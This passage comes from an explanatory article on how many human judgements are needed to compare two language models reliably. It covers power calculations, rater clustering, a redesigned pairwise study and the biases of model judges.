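Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of judgements.

| True win rate | δ | Independent judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 66% | 0.16 | 103 |
| 73% | 0.23 | 50 |
| 82% | 0.32 | 26 |

With 100 independent judgements, a team can reliably detect a win rate only if it is about 66% or higher. With 50 judgements, that threshold rises to about 73%. If the true win rate is 60%, a study with 100 judgements has a roughly even chance of a significant result.

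The formula counts only decisive judgements. Lee found a median tie rate of 21% in the closest Arena comparisons, so a team that needs 263 decisive judgements should expect to collect about 333 in total.

### How close real models are

Lee found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. In six of them (17.6%) the margin was 0.10 or less, so the better model won at most 60% of the time. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires 506 judgements. By Lee's formula a margin of 0.10 needs only 263, although he writes that all pairs with margins of 0.10 or less need at least 500.

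Most of the pairs were much easier to separate. The median margin across all 34 was 0.32, so in a typical pair one model won about 82% of the time, and 26 judgements are enough to detect that. The result is significant if one model wins at least 19 of the 26. A small study can therefore be adequate when one model is much better than the other.

Thirty-four pairs are too few to estimate either figure precisely. The true share of close pairs could be from about 8% to 34%, and Lee's interval for the median margin corresponds to between 19 and 56 judgements. Lee also suggests that pairs with a clear winner tended to get more votes, so his sample probably contains too few close ones. Leading models are now much closer together. Separating the first and fiftieth models on Arena's leaderboard of early May 2026 would take more than 500 independent judgements.

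Close comparisons are common outside text too. On Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between generated images, 14.2% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code each model wrote, 41% of model pairs did. These shares are rough because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, and two equally good models would show a margin above 0.10 in about a third of samples that small.

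### Whether better prompts help

The evidence is mixed for Lee's argument that a fixed set of well-chosen prompts, like MT-Bench's, makes differences between models easier to detect. When he drew the same number of votes for each pair of models, MT-Bench usually separated the models more clearly than Arena did. But among the pairs with the most votes, MT-Bench's median margin was slightly smaller than Arena's (0.285 against 0.321), and its share of close pairs was slightly larger (three of 15). The two collections contain different pairs of models, so neither result isolates the effect of the prompts.

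Lee also looked at pairs of models that appear in both collections, and reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. This figure is hard to trust, because nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair. With a single vote, a prompt's win rate is either 0% or 100%, so ordinary disagreement between raters looks like a difference between prompts. MT-Bench collected several votes per prompt, so an analyst can separate some of that disagreement from differences between prompts.

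Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread evenly across prompts, no strategy can gain much by finding the kinds of prompt on which they differ most and concentrating the remaining judgements there. When he replayed the MT-Bench votes, such a strategy raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, and on Arena it did not help at all. Both MT-Bench figures are barely above 5%, the share of studies that would find a significant difference if the models were equal. Concentrating on some prompts also means that the result no longer describes the full range of requests.

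### The cost of rater error

Rater error shrinks the measured margin and so raises the requirement. Suppose a share *p* of raters' true preferences are for model A, and each judgement picks the wrong response with probability *e*. Some judgements favour A correctly and others favour it by mistake:

measured win rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = 50% + δ(1 − 2*e*)

Under the simplest assumptions, the people who judged the same answers again after three days had an error rate of 0.20. A true preference of 60% then appears as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The margin over 50% shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so the comparison needs about 731 judgements instead of 263. The retest data also fit error rates as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.32, and the number of judgements needed varies greatly over that range.

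| Error rate | Measured win rate when the true one is 60% | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 263 |
| 0.09 | 58.2% | 391 |
| 0.20 | 56.0% | 731 |
| 0.32 | 53.6% | 2,029 |

This correction applies only when a team starts from what raters would choose if they made no mistakes. Lee's margins come from real votes, which already include the voters' errors, so correcting them would count the errors twice. The correction also assumes that mistakes favour neither model.

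### Several judgements from one rater

Judgements are not independent when one person makes many of them, because they share that person's taste. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, here measures how much more alike two choices by the same rater are than two choices by different raters. If each rater makes *m* judgements, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and dividing the total number of judgements by it gives the effective number, which is how many independent judgements would be equally informative.

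Suppose five raters each judge 20 pairs of responses, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.08 = 2.52, so their 100 judgements are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. A sample of that size can detect a win rate of about 76% or higher, compared with the 66% that the formula gives for 100. If all five raters judge the same 20 pairs, their judgements of each pair may also be correlated, which would reduce the effective number further.

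A correlation of 0.08 is realistic for differences in taste between raters. At that level, raters' personal win rates for a model have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so if the average were 50%, roughly two thirds of raters would fall between 36% and 64%. The spread among the seven students who compared short stories implies a correlation of roughly 0.09. If their 420 choices were independent, the overall figure of 55.2% would have a 95% interval of 50% to 60% and would just be significant. With a correlation of 0.09, the choices are equivalent to about 70 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 43% to 67%.

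Giving the same five raters more pairs helps only up to a point. As the number of pairs grows, the effective number of judgements approaches a limit of 5/0.08, or about 62. Five raters with these tastes therefore can't reliably detect a win rate below about 70%, even if they judge thousands of pairs. A team can ignore this limit if it draws conclusions only about what those five people prefer.

Lee found practically no clustering in his data, but he grouped the votes by prompt, and over 99.9% of those groups contained a single vote. His test therefore could not show whether votes by the same visitor were correlated. In an appendix, Lee considers the extreme case in which all the votes form one group, as though one person had cast them. In that case, with a correlation of just 0.001, no number of judgements would be enough for a margin of 0.05, which normally needs 1,051.

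In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used safety ratings of 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. They simulated a model whose ratings matched the human ones and a worse copy in which they randomly altered 30% of the ratings, then tested whether they could tell the two apart. When they drew different raters for each conversation, a comparison of accuracy using 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019. When they kept the same raters throughout, as a real study would, the p-value rose to 0.045.

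Pandita and colleagues also used toxicity ratings of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tested only certain totals, including 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be well below or above fivefold.

Raters can also judge alike because they share circumstances, such as a night shift or a religious festival. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the design effect to these groups. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.01 within groups would reduce the effective number of raters to about 334. The paper distinguishes this loss of precision from a shift in the average win rate. If 30% of raters are in a state that moves their win rate by 10 points, the average moves by 3 points, and recruiting more raters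 under the same conditions will not change that.

### Why significant results overstate the difference

An analyst who treats the 100 judgements by five raters as independent will call any win rate above about 60% or below about 40% significant. The real uncertainty is larger, so two equally preferred models would produce a "significant" winner about 22% of the time instead of 5%.

If the analyst allows for the clustering and works with 40 effective judgements, a model must win about 65.5% of the time for the result to be significant. If its true win rate is 60%, every significant result in its favour overstates the margin by at least half. The table shows how often such a study would find a significant difference and the average win rate it would report when it correctly found one.

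| True win rate | Chance of a significant result | Average win rate in significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 24% | 70% |
| 70% | 72% | 74% |
| 76% | 91% | 77% |

A reported win rate of 70% is thus about what a reader should expect whether the true rate is 55% or 60%. If the true rate is 55%, about one significant result in 20 also favours the wrong model. Rater error makes true preferences harder to detect. With an error rate of 0.20, a true preference of 60% would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time, and the preference would have to be about 93% for the study to detect it reliably.

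The exaggeration comes from selection. The average of all such studies, significant or not, would be about right, but researchers are more likely to publish and repeat the significant ones. This may partly explain why the small early experiments on mood and life satisfaction found much larger effects than later replications did.

### What a null result leaves open

If the five raters' judgements split 50–50, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 66%. The models may be equal, or people in general may prefer either one by 60% to 40%. Lee therefore warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence that two models are equally good.

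*What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of which infographics people prefer, accounts well for the correlation between choices made by the same participant. Each participant made about 12 choices. With a correlation of 0.05, the paper estimates that all the choices together were worth about 700 independent ones, enough to detect effects of about 7.5 percentage points with 80% power. The measured effect of colour was only 0.5 points, which the paper notes is consistent with either no effect or one too small to detect. The result does make a large effect unlikely.

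To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, a team needs an equivalence test, like the one used to compare replies written as a friend and as a therapist. If the team counts any true win rate between 45% and 55% as equal, it needs nearly 1,100 independent judgements for a 90% chance of confirming this when the models are equal. It would need about as many to detect a 5-point difference.

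Lee recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate the margin. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, and the formula requires 731 judgements. But 50 judgements are too few to estimate a margin that small, because the 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, the team would need only 66 judgements, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. A safer approach is to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which model to release, and plan the number of judgements around that.

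Lee also concludes, too strongly, that nobody should treat a human evaluation as reliable evidence unless its researchers have shown that it could detect the difference. A confidence interval that allows for clustering shows which differences the data rule out, even if nobody calculated the power in advance.

### Ratings per item

Researchers often ask three to five people to rate each item and treat the average or majority as the correct answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item are too few to compare two models reliably.

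No existing dataset has enough ratings to test this directly, so Homan and colleagues built a simulator and fitted it to seven real datasets. One contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity on a five-point scale. Another has a test set of 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, which people rated for offensiveness. Both have five ratings per item.

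The simulator draws an average rating and a spread for each item, because people agree about some comments more than others. It then draws individual ratings around that average. It produces ratings for a group of people, an ideal model that follows the same pattern, and a second model that the researchers made slightly worse. They repeated this thousands of times to see how many items and ratings a test needs to distinguish the two models.

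When Homan and colleagues measured how far each model's average rating was from the human average, a comparison of two models on 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. That is 25,000 human ratings, far more than most test sets contain. The benefit of extra ratings depends on the measure, which affects how a team should divide its budget between raters and items. The simulator treats ratings of different items as independent, even though people rate many items each. Pandita and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, removed that assumption and found that the requirements rose.

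The figure of 25 does not apply directly to a comparison of two chatbots, because Homan and colleagues tested how closely each model reproduces human ratings and so needed an accurate human average for every item. A team that wants only an overall win rate can collect one judgement on each of many pairs, because errors on single pairs largely average out. A team needs more ratings per pair if it wants to know which response to a particular prompt people prefer. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, detecting that preference takes about 263 raters for that pair.

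### How many raters studies use

Published evaluations rarely come near these numbers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged models' answers to medical questions and similar tasks. Twenty-two studies used one or two raters, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more. The other three did not clearly describe their raters. The review mostly uses "reliability" to mean whether a model's answers can be trusted, rather than whether raters agree. However, the limitation that the reviewed studies mentioned most often was the subjectivity of human judgement.

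Small panels are a bigger problem when clinicians disagree, as they did when rating advice for people with diabetes in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026). For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.272 for a single rater and 0.529 for the average of three. At that level of agreement, it would take 11 clinicians to reach 0.80, a common standard for a reliable average. Agreement was lowest on clinical accuracy, at 0.087 for a single rater, perhaps because nearly all the answers were accurate.

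Many studies do not report agreement. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies that used language models to judge medical output. Thirteen (26.5%) used no human experts to check the model judge, and 21 (42.9%) used between one and four. Thirteen studies reported Cohen's kappa, and four reported an intraclass correlation. Some of those figures probably describe agreement between a model and a person, so fewer studies may have measured agreement between people.

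Reporting is somewhat better in language research generally. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer model-written texts. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement between raters. Only 9% of all the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

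The median study in Mei and colleagues' review had three raters and 170 samples. If three raters each compared 170 pairs of responses with an intraclass correlation of 0.08, their 510 judgements would be equivalent to about 35 independent ones, and the study would reliably detect a preference only if the win rate was about 77% or higher. If the raters' tastes were more alike, with a correlation of 0.02, the same judgements would be equivalent to about 116 independent ones, and the study could detect a win rate as low as 65%. A team cannot estimate this correlation for its own study unless it records which rater made each judgement.

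## A small pairwise study redesigned to control for its raters

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for a chatbot that advises tenants. It collects both models' replies to 80 tenants' questions, and five colleagues read all 80 pairs in one afternoon. For each pair, they answer one question, "Which reply is more helpful and reasonable?" Model A's reply is always on the left. The colleagues choose it in 228 of 400 comparisons, or 57%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 5 points, so the company announces that A is better.

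The study is invented, but its size and methods are typical. Its result could come from the five raters' tastes, the time of day, which side of the screen each response was on, or the wording of the question, and nobody could tell from the data. The table describes a redesigned version, which would take about 24 hours of raters' time instead of 16.

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "More helpful and reasonable" | Two defined questions, one of them named in advance as the main one |
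| Raters | Five colleagues | 40 tenants |
| Pairs per rater | All 80 | 10 of the 80, so five people judge each pair |
| Schedule | One afternoon | Two short sessions on different days, at varied hours |
| Sides | A always on the left | Random, with each model on the left half the time |
| Possible answers | A or B | A, B, "about equal" or "cannot judge" |
| Extra judgements per rater | None | Two practice pairs, one pair of identical replies, two repeated pairs |
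| Analysis | Overall percentage | Mixed-effects model, registered in advance |

### One meaning per question

A rater who finds one reply more helpful and the other more reasonable can't answer the original question well, so the rebuilt study splits it in two. Raters first answer, "Which reply would do more to help this tenant solve the problem?" The second question depends on what the company means by "reasonable". If it means fair, raters judge which reply treats the tenant and landlord more fairly. If it means well reasoned, they judge which reply gives better grounds for its advice.

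In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners judged synthetic voices on how human they sounded and, separately, on which they preferred in conversation, and the results differed. Such a difference can also arise because people choose more consistently on one question than on the other. The paper tests for this by checking whether the voices' strengths on one question are proportional to their strengths on the other, as they would be if consistency were the only difference.

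A rater's overall impression can influence their answers to specific questions, even when the questions are asked separately. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, makes raters submit an overall choice and locks it before showing them six specific questions. This stops raters from changing the overall choice to fit their later answers, though the overall choice may still influence those answers. The tenant study can lock the answer to its main question in the same way.

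If the company also shows raters an expert's reply as a standard, that reply may shift their scores. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested this kind of standard by having 77 crowd workers score chatbot replies for readability and coherence on a scale with no upper limit. About half the workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When both questions were on one screen, the average score was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. Agreement between raters was also higher with the reference, with an intraclass correlation for readability of 0.92 compared with 0.74.

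The reference may have raised agreement by pulling all the workers' scores towards the same number, rather than by making them better judges. With each question on its own screen, the reference raised scores by 8 points instead of 14, and agreement on readability fell slightly. Each group had only about 20 workers, and Santhanam and colleagues call the study exploratory. They could not tell whether the number or the text of the reference caused the effect.

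Raters making pairwise choices don't assign scores, but if they have seen an expert's reply, they might still pick whichever response resembles it. Nobody appears to have tested this, so the rebuilt study defines its questions and doesn't show raters an expert's reply.

### Raters, blinding and a pilot

Tenants replace the colleagues as raters because tenants will use the chatbot and the company wants to know what they prefer. Tenants' tastes still differ from one another, so the budget has to allow for that.

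It also removes some conflicts of interest. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a 12-item list from business psychology for people who design rating tasks. Several items point to faults in the original study. For self-interest, the designer asks whether raters have any reason to favour one answer, and a colleague who helped set up model A might. For groupthink, the designer asks whether raters can tell what others chose, which is likely if all five sit in one room. For sunk costs, the designer asks whether raters know at the start how long the task will take.

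Draws and colleagues recommend using the list before data collection, while the design can still change. The list helps a team find possible biases but not measure them.

Blinding removes the influence of a model's name and reputation, but it can't hide the length and tone of its replies or a habit of ending them with a question. Colleagues who use model A every day may recognise it from these traits alone. Tenants probably won't, and the company can check by asking them at the end to guess which replies came from the same model.

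Ten other tenants then take part in a pilot. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, suggest having experts judge a sample independently and revising the guidelines if agreement is low. They also describe a procedure in which workers flag unclear cases and the team adds a few of these to the instructions with an explanation. For preferences, the team should stop revising once people understand the questions in the same way, because continuing until they agree on the answers would teach them the team's own taste. Short interviews help to distinguish misunderstandings from differences in taste. The company uses the pilot only to fix the task, not to estimate the win rate.

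Finally, the company registers its analysis by storing a dated plan where others can check it. The plan fixes the main question, the number of raters, how to handle ties, the rules for excluding anyone and the statistical model. Without a plan, the company could choose afterwards between two questions, and between keeping and dropping raters who failed a check, which would give it four chances of a false "significant" result instead of one.

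*Qistas* (2026), a registered protocol for testing the fairness of language models, also fixes its budget in advance. Its largest version has two people judge 7,200 responses each, and if that takes too many hours, the researchers cut the sample to fit the budget. The protocol shows good practice, but it isn't evidence that registration makes human evaluations more accurate.

### Both replies, random sides

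The original study correctly had each colleague read both replies together, so a colleague's strictness cancelled out in the comparison. The rebuilt study keeps this feature.

Comparing the scores a rater gives to two replies cancels out the rater's strictness, as a direct choice does. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies, with two students on each pair. The students scored every reply from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two replies in each pair. Agreement between students was almost the same for choices (a kappa of 0.40) as for the preferences implied by their scores (0.38).

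Each of these students scored both replies in a pair, so a student's strictness cancelled out of the scores as well as the choices. This may be why the result seems to conflict with *JudgmentBench*, in which choices recovered the order of quality far better than rubric scores did. Choices still have an advantage when replies are close in quality. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

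However, a team shouldn't switch formats halfway. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the preference implied by a student's scores matched the one the same student stated directly only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer.

Randomising which side each model's reply appears on stops a habit of favouring the left from helping either model. In the original study, a bias like that of Bing's experienced judges would explain a point or two of A's 7-point lead, and a bias like that of its untrained judges would explain most of it. The habit still adds noise after randomisation, because someone who always clicks left casts votes that don't depend on the replies.

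Without randomisation, a side bias is hard to distinguish from a difference in quality. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first replies were probably better, since the students had also given them higher scores when judging replies one at a time. The tenant company has no individual scores to compare, so it needs to randomise which side each reply appears on.

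### Short sessions on different days

At 25 judgements an hour, the rate *Qistas* uses for planning, 80 pairs would take each colleague more than three hours. By the end, some may have been too tired to read long replies properly. In the rebuilt study, each session has seven or eight judgements and lasts under 20 minutes.

Short sessions reduce fatigue, but a larger share of the judgements comes from people still getting used to the task. In two of the studies of sequential labelling, people's early judgements differed from their later ones. Each session therefore starts with a practice pair, which the company discards, and the remaining pairs come in random order.

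Spreading the sessions over different hours and days reduces the bias that any one time might introduce. If everyone works on the same Friday afternoon, and tiredness makes them prefer short replies, the whole result shifts and adding raters will not correct it. When the company assigns sessions at random to mornings, evenings and weekends, such effects differ from person to person and partly average out, though they still add noise. The evidence that the hour affects ratings comes from Bing's ratings of single web pages, and nobody appears to have tested whether it changes which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

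### Ties, repeats and identical pairs

The original study forced a choice, so a colleague who saw no difference still had to pick one. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* did the same and lists this as a limitation, because it can make indifference look like a preference. When Dsouza and Kovatchev allowed "no preference", students chose it in 20% of judgements.

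The rebuilt study offers "about equal" for raters who see no difference and "cannot judge" for raters who lack the knowledge to decide. A single "tie" button would mix the two. The extra options remove some random votes but also leave fewer decisive ones. They also let raters' habits affect the results, since some people call a tie much more readily than others. The study omits the "both bad" option used in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* because strict raters would choose it more often. The company can ask separately whether either reply is unacceptable.

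In the second session, each tenant judges two pairs from the first session again, with the sides swapped. This gives 80 repeats, or 20% of the main judgements. Only the first judgement of each pair counts towards the win rate. The repeats measure how often people change their minds, but they do not remove any effect. If 70% of decisive repeats matched and there were few ties, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 80%. Under the simple model of rater error, that range corresponds to an error rate between 0.11 and 0.28. This estimate is rough, but the company would have none without the repeats.

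Each tenant also sees one pair with two identical replies. "About equal" is the right answer, so anyone who chooses a side is guessing, clicking from habit or not reading. With 40 such judgements, the company could detect a strong shared preference for one side, but not a bias of 2 points. There seems to be no research on whether people who fail this check also judge real pairs badly, so one failure is a poor reason to exclude someone.

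### Measuring mood without selecting for it

Tenants rate how pleasant and how tired they feel on two seven-point scales before each session, so that the replies cannot yet have affected their mood. The company can use these ratings to see whether one session was unusual, for instance because a rent rise was in the news.

If half the tenants were in a bad mood, a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 points between the win rate in their judgements and in everyone else's. Asking tenants about their mood may also change how much it affects their judgements. In Schwarz and Clore's experiments, people relied less on their mood once they had noticed an irrelevant cause for it. Asking could therefore improve the judgements slightly, but no study appears to have tried a mood scale in comparisons of language models.

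Mortágua's (2025) master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, goes further and proposes assigning work according to mood and fatigue. Its recommendation system picks an annotator for each item based on past accuracy, current mood and recent workload. The system reduced labelling errors, but Mortágua simulated the annotators, assuming that each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raised accuracy by 6% and that fatigue lowered it by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. The result therefore shows only that a system could exploit such effects if they exist in people.

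The simulated tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, also had right answers. But in a preference study, choosing cheerful, rested raters would change whose preferences the company measures. Tenants with a housing problem are often not cheerful or rested, so the redesigned study records raters' mood but doesn't use it to select them.

### Dividing 400 judgements between people and pairs

The number of raters matters more than any of these precautions. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab explains how to plan a study by dividing each source of variation by the number of times the study samples it. For a win rate, the calculation is

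(standard error)² = rater variance / raters + pair variance / pairs + residual variance / judgements

Rater variance measures how much A's win rate differs between people, and pair variance measures how much it differs between tenants' questions. The residual covers everything else, including a person's reaction to a particular pair. Suppose the three variances are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.21. They sum to 0.25, the variance of a single choice between two evenly matched models. A variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

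These values are realistic. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* estimated both sources of variation in 18 separate analyses. The median variances were 0.38 for raters and 0.28 for pairs on the log-odds scale, or about 0.024 and 0.018 on the scale used here. These estimates come from seven students who compared short stories, so the variances could differ a lot on other tasks.

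In the original study, five colleagues judged the same 80 pairs:

0.02/5 + 0.02/80 + 0.21/400 = 0.00400 + 0.00025 + 0.00053 = 0.00478

The standard error is the square root, 0.069. The usual formula, which treats all 400 judgements as independent, gives 0.025. The table compares several ways of collecting 400 judgements and shows the lowest win rate each would detect 90% of the time.

| Design | Standard error | Detectable win rate |
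|---|---|---|
| Usual formula, ignoring raters and pairs | 0.025 | 58% |
| 5 raters, all judging the same 80 pairs | 0.069 | 72% |
| 40 raters, all judging the same 10 pairs | 0.055 | 68% |
| 20 raters, all judging the same 20 pairs | 0.050 | 66% |
| 40 raters, each judging 10 of 80 pairs | 0.036 | 62% |

The company's margin of error should have been about 14 points, not 5, and its interval should have run from 43% to 71%. If tenants' preferences were evenly divided, and the colleagues were a random sample of tenants, the company would declare a winner in 48% of studies like the original.

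The five raters account for 84% of the squared error, so doubling the pairs to 160 would lower the standard error only from 0.069 to 0.066. Having 40 raters all judge the same ten pairs would make the result depend too heavily on ten questions. The rebuilt study does better than all of these designs because its raters do not all read the same pairs, which lets it sample both 40 people and 80 questions with the same 400 judgements.

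If recruiting 40 tenants is too expensive, 20 tenants who each judge 20 of the 80 pairs give a standard error of 0.042, still much lower than the original. With only five raters, the true uncertainty is even larger than the table shows, because five people are too few to estimate reliably how much people differ.

Ties reduce precision slightly. If a fifth of the judgements are ties, the rebuilt study has 320 decisive ones and a standard error of 0.037. A win rate of 57% would then have an interval from about 50% to 64%, so even the rebuilt study might not settle the question. To detect a true rate of 57% reliably, the company would need roughly 125 tenants, each judging ten pairs from a pool of 200.

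### A mixed-effects model for the choices

The analysis estimates the preference for A together with the differences between raters and between pairs. For rater *r* and pair *i*, using decisive judgements only, the model is

log odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁ × side + *u*ᵣ + *w*ᵢ

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. They are 0 when the two choices are equally likely. "Side" is +½ when A is on the left and −½ when it is on the right.

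- β₀ is the preference for A of a typical rater on a typical pair, with no advantage from either side. If β₀ is 0.41, this rater chooses A 60% of the time.
- β₁ is the general pull of the left side. If β₁ is 0.20, the typical rater chooses A 62% of the time when it is on the left and 58% when it is on the right.
- *u*ᵣ is how much more rater *r* favours A than the typical rater does. The model estimates the variance of these values. If it is 0.38, about two thirds of raters have personal win rates between 45% and 74%.
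- *w*ᵢ is how much more people favour A on pair *i* than on a typical pair. A large variance means that A is better for some questions and B for others, which may be more useful to the company than the average.

The model has no separate residual term because the randomness in each choice serves as the residual. It also can't separate a tenant's lasting reaction to a particular pair from a temporary one, and two repeats per tenant are too few to help much.

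Some raters may favour the left side and others the right, and these biases would cancel out in β₁. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* includes a term for each listener's bias towards one side. With ten choices per person, the tenant study can only roughly estimate how much this bias varies between raters. The registered plan should specify a simpler model in case the fuller one fails to fit.

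*PLURAL* (2026) gives an example from a blind comparison with raters in India, Brazil and Japan. Its formula has terms for the participant, the question and the country, and it estimates a 0.66 probability that raters preferred the new model to the original. The estimate was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the preference was not statistically significant. Three countries are too few to estimate how much countries vary in general, so the separate results are easier to interpret than the overall one. A linear model serves the same purpose for scores, and *PRISM-X* (2026) fits one to ratings from 0 to 100, with a term for each participant.

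A mixed-effects model cannot fix the original study's flaws. With five raters, software may estimate the variance between them as zero, and the analysis then overstates precision nearly as much as the usual formula does. The model also can't separate a preference for A from a preference for the left side, because A was always on the left.

β₀ describes a typical rater, while a win rate describes the average over everyone. In the example, 60% for the typical rater on a typical pair corresponds to an average of about 59%. The company should convert its result to the average before reporting it as a win rate. Its report should then include:

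- the exact wording of each question, and which one was the main one
- how many raters took part, who they were, and how many pairs each judged
- the win rate, with an interval that allows for both raters and pairs
- the shares of "about equal" and "cannot judge", and the win rate with ties counted as half
- the side effect and the variances for raters and pairs
- raw agreement between raters, kappa, and agreement on the repeated pairs
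- every exclusion, and every departure from the registered plan
- the individual judgements, with an anonymous code for each rater and the time of each session

Rater codes cost nothing to keep, but Pandita and colleagues found that public benchmarks often leave them out.

### Letting a model do the judging

The company could use a language model instead of tenants to judge which reply is better. A model judge costs little and can compare all 80 pairs in both orders without fatigue, but it counts as only one rater in the budget formula. Running it a thousand times reduces the noise in its verdicts, but they still reflect a single judge's preferences, which may differ from those of tenants.

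Model judges can also be very repeatable and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges with about 541,000 judgements. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured position bias as how far the judge's rate of picking one position was from 50%. They also tested 16 of the judges for repeatability, and two scored above 0.95 despite marked position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so it chose its favoured position about 69% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 0.125.

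Of the 21 judges, 17 were much less biased, with scores below 0.06. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that the bias depends on the judge. One model favoured the first response on 72% of questions and another on 59%, which is compatible with chance for 29 questions. A team can deal with position bias by running every pair in both orders and counting a win only when the verdicts agree.

High repeatability depends partly on settings. Norman and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, left the randomness on for three open models. The most consistent of them gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons between chatbots. Turning the randomness off slightly lowered the models' accuracy at checking summaries, while taking a majority vote over three runs raised it by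 one to three points.

Swapping the order does not remove other biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that model judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. The gap grew to 9 points on overall quality when one response was at least twice as long as the other. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and writer, the judge also favoured its own or related models by 5 to 11 points. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict, so the effect may depend on the instructions and the task. They switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and their newest judges date from March 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

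The most important check is agreement with people, and raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability here too. Norman and colleagues found that judges matched human verdicts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally common verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and poor agreement on ties probably accounts for much of the rest.

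A model judge that agreed with people on past material may not agree with them on new material. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tuned a group of model judges on 97 older stories, where the group's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.64. On new stories, the group preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people chose it in 55.2%. The tenant company would have to check a model judge against tenants' choices on the company's own pairs, so it would need to recruit tenants anyway.

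Once the study has people's choices, a model judge can add to them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulates studies in which a model labels all 2,000 items and people label a random subset. It finds that the model's probabilities help more than its plain verdicts. In the simplest version, the analyst measures the model's error on the subset and subtracts it. Suppose a model judge prefers A in 70% of 2,000 pairs. On 200 random pairs that people also judged, the model prefers A in 71% and people in 58%. The model is 13 points too favourable to A, so the corrected win rate is 57%.

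This improves on using the 200 human judgements alone only if the model agrees with people often enough. If we treat the judgements as independent, the human choices alone have a standard error of 3.5 points. If the model matches people on 85% of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If it matches them on 65%, as the model judges of short stories did, the standard error rises to about 4.2 points, and the company would do better to ignore the model.
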